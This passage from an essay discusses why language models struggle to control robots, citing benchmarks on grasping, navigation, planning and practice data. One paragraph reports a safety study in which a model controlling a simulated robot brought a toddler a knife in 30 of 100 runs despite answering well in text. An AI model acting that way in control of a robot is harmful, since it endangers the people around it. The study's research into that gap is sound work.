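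Berman and colleagues found equally large effects in simulation. Language models that specified each movement of the gripper completed between 0% and 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. The researchers then gave the models a cursor that they could place on the gripper's camera image to get the identity and distance of the object there. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole scene made little difference, although they contain much of the same information. The models apparently needed a way to look up one precise distance. A person can usually judge such a distance by eye, so the cursor also made up for weak perception.

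Programs written by language models show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a study in which models wrote code for seven manipulation tasks. They did badly without human-written functions, but automated debugging and a growing library of their own functions closed much of the gap. In *Robotics Harness Optimization*, a coding agent that wrote its program once, without revising it, succeeded in 210 of 700 held-out trials. A loop that kept revising the code, using the same model and tools, succeeded in 490. The improvement came from the system learning from its mistakes as well as from better controls.

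With the right setup, language models can even overtake trained robot models. On NVIDIA's RoboLab, a simulated test, an agent built on a language model succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 attempts, or 86.0%. The best of the trained robot models succeeded in about 50%.

### Missing practice or missing ability

Some results suggest that experience would help as well as better controls. Einsia AI (2026) built more than 10,000 simulated tasks from videos of real robots and fine-tuned a language model on about 17,000 recorded attempts. The model's success rate on 500 tasks it hadn't trained on rose from 0.8% to 21.2%. The figures come from the company's press release, but a model that simply wasn't intelligent enough for such work shouldn't have improved so much.

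Newer general models have also become much better at handling objects. Understanding Robots reports that on Robocurve's test of putting a block in a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 95%. This result is harder to assign to either reading. If OpenAI did not add much robot data, Astra's improvement must come from better general abilities, such as spatial reasoning, and earlier models did badly partly because they were weaker in those abilities. Speed remains a problem. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised model called GEN-1.5 both worked out that they had to move it, but Opus took seven minutes and GEN-1.5 took seven seconds.

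The best evidence for a deeper limit comes from tasks that need no delicate handling. Berman and colleagues gave models a trained walking controller for the four-legged robot, so the models only had to choose its speed and direction. In one task, a model saw a map of a course and had to plan every movement in advance. The models succeeded on an easy L-shaped course after a few practice runs, but neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview succeeded once on a harder course, even after 20. None of the models could steer the real robot around a loop of office corridors, because they lost track of where they were and whether they had already turned. Motor data would not fix this, and Lumine 2 has similar trouble with memory in games.

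When Robots' Last Exam split its long jobs into separate short tasks with everything already in position, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80. At that rate, it would complete four independent steps in a row only about 11% of the time. Part of its difficulty with long jobs therefore comes from accumulated error, which better grasping would reduce. The rest may come from losing track of what it has already done.

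Models can also fail because they misjudge the scene in front of them, even when they can identify the right action in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use. But the result shows that a model's answers in text can be a poor guide to how it will act when it controls a robot.

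Controls and practice probably explain most of the failures at grasping, since changing the controls has such large effects even when the model stays the same. They explain the failures at navigation and planning less convincingly. Neither kind of failure shows whether general intelligence needs a body.

A robot's hardware is usually not the obstacle. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them remotely, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). The hardware could therefore do the job under human control. But a human operator has both intelligence and a lifetime of experience handling cups, so this comparison can't show whether the software lacked intelligence or experience.

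The definition of intelligence also affects how much a shortage of data excuses a model's poor performance. Morris and colleagues would rate a model that learned to load dishwashers from a million recordings as highly as one that learned from five, but Chollet would count the need for a million recordings as a weakness.

Researchers could better distinguish the two readings by having people operate the simulated humanoid through the models' interface, with the same camera images, commands and five practice episodes. If people loaded the dishwasher easily, the interface could not be the main problem, but if they also dropped most of the dishes, the models' failures would be much weaker evidence about the models' intelligence.
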